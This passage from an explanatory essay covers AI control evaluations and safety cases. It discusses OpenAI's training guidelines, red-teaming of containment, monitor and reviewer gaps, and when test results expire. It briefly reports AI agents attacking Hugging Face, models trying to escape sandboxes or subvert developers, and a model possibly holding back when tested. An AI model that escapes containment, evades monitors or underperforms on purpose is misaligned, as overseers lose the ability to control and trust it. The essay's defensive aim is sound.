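4. The response works. When the monitoring program raises an alarm, someone reads it in time, has the authority to stop the agent, and knows how to remove what it has done.
5. Nothing important has changed since the test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the third premise can fail. When employees began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the tests run before they got access had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. Long tasks gave the model more opportunities to do something unwanted, so short tests were a poor guide to how it would behave on them.

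The fourth premise is easy to neglect because the red team's work may end when the defenders notice it. The evaluators should let some attacks continue until the defenders have contained them, including at least one on a weekend, when the person who can stop the agent may be asleep.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If the company is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and its doubts about them are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The hospitals could still be safe if a premise were false, but the test would no longer be a good reason to think so. So the company will usually gain more by working on its weakest premise than by running another thousand attempts.

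### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that score well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability adds complexity that nobody planned.

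The documents cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. For that stage, they address several of the five premises. OpenAI wants red teams to attack the containment repeatedly with versions of the model still in training, which keeps the red team's skill close to the model's. It also wants them to attack every service the model could touch, which makes it harder to get the scope of the test wrong.

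Some of the rules would be useful in any safety case. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of staff must look for holes in the argument, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run as soon as someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

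The automatic pause is the best of these ideas because it doesn't depend on someone reading the alert in time. The value of the dissent depends on how free its author is to offend colleagues who want to start training. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. He calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

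He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. A company that counts only successful attacks could record no incidents even if its model attacked every day, and would learn of the danger only when a safeguard failed.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes and contact agents they should not have access to. This is a sensible way to keep the test up to date, although a model that attacks its own containment may hold back.

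Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is meant to complement these safety cases. thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three are about the models' inclinations. A control evaluation could provide evidence only for the fourth, so a safety case that rested on all four would have to keep the two kinds of evidence separate.

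Outsiders usually see a developer's evidence in a system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model. A system card can report good tests without being a safety case. To use one as a safety case for the billing company, a reader would also need to know which permissions and safeguards the tests covered, how strong the red team was, and whether the billing company's monitoring resembled the developer's.

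### When a result expires

EU law requires some financial firms to undergo these tests at least every three years. The leading AI model has lately changed about every seven weeks, so a company that always used the leading model and tested every three years would go through about 22 models between tests. If a test took the 60 weeks that the ECB allows for a bank, it would be out of date before it finished.

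Control evaluators should therefore retest when the system changes and use a fixed date only as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed. OpenAI has promised something similar for its model safety reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it reviews whether to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other systems increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extends its risk assessments in some cases to models that only the company's staff use, where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

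Another possible trigger is a capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. They propose defining that level partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at planning an attack without reaching the threshold, so control evaluators would need to measure the relevant skills directly.

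For the billing company, at least the following changes should void all or part of a result:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or more training for the present one | The model may be more skilled than the red team | The whole test, including the comparison of the red team with the model |
| A new permission, tool or connection | The agent has a route that the red team never had | The threat model and attacks that use the new route |
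| More copies, or copies that share more information | The agents get more attempts and can coordinate | Attacks by several copies, and the test of the reviewer's workload |
| A new monitoring program, or less time for the reviewer | The defenders may miss attacks they used to catch | All the attacks, with new ones designed for the new defences |
| More frequent releases | The defenders have less time to find a weakness | The comparison of containment times with the new deadline |
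| A leak of the safeguards' design | The model may know more than the red team did | Nothing, if the red team already had full knowledge |

Withdrawing a permission usually won't invalidate the result. But engineers sometimes misjudge the effect of their own changes, as the designers of Multics did when they unlocked the register, so someone outside the team should decide which changes invalidate it. The company can also rerun its old attacks after every change, which takes little work once they exist. If any of them now succeeds, the result is no longer valid, but if they all fail, the company has learned only that it hasn't reopened an old vulnerability.

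The billing company uses a supplier's model over the internet, so the supplier could update the model without telling the company. The company should ask for a fixed version and for notice before that version changes. If a new version arrives before the retest is finished, the company can run it with fewer permissions, for instance by letting it only suggest changes, which an employee then writes.
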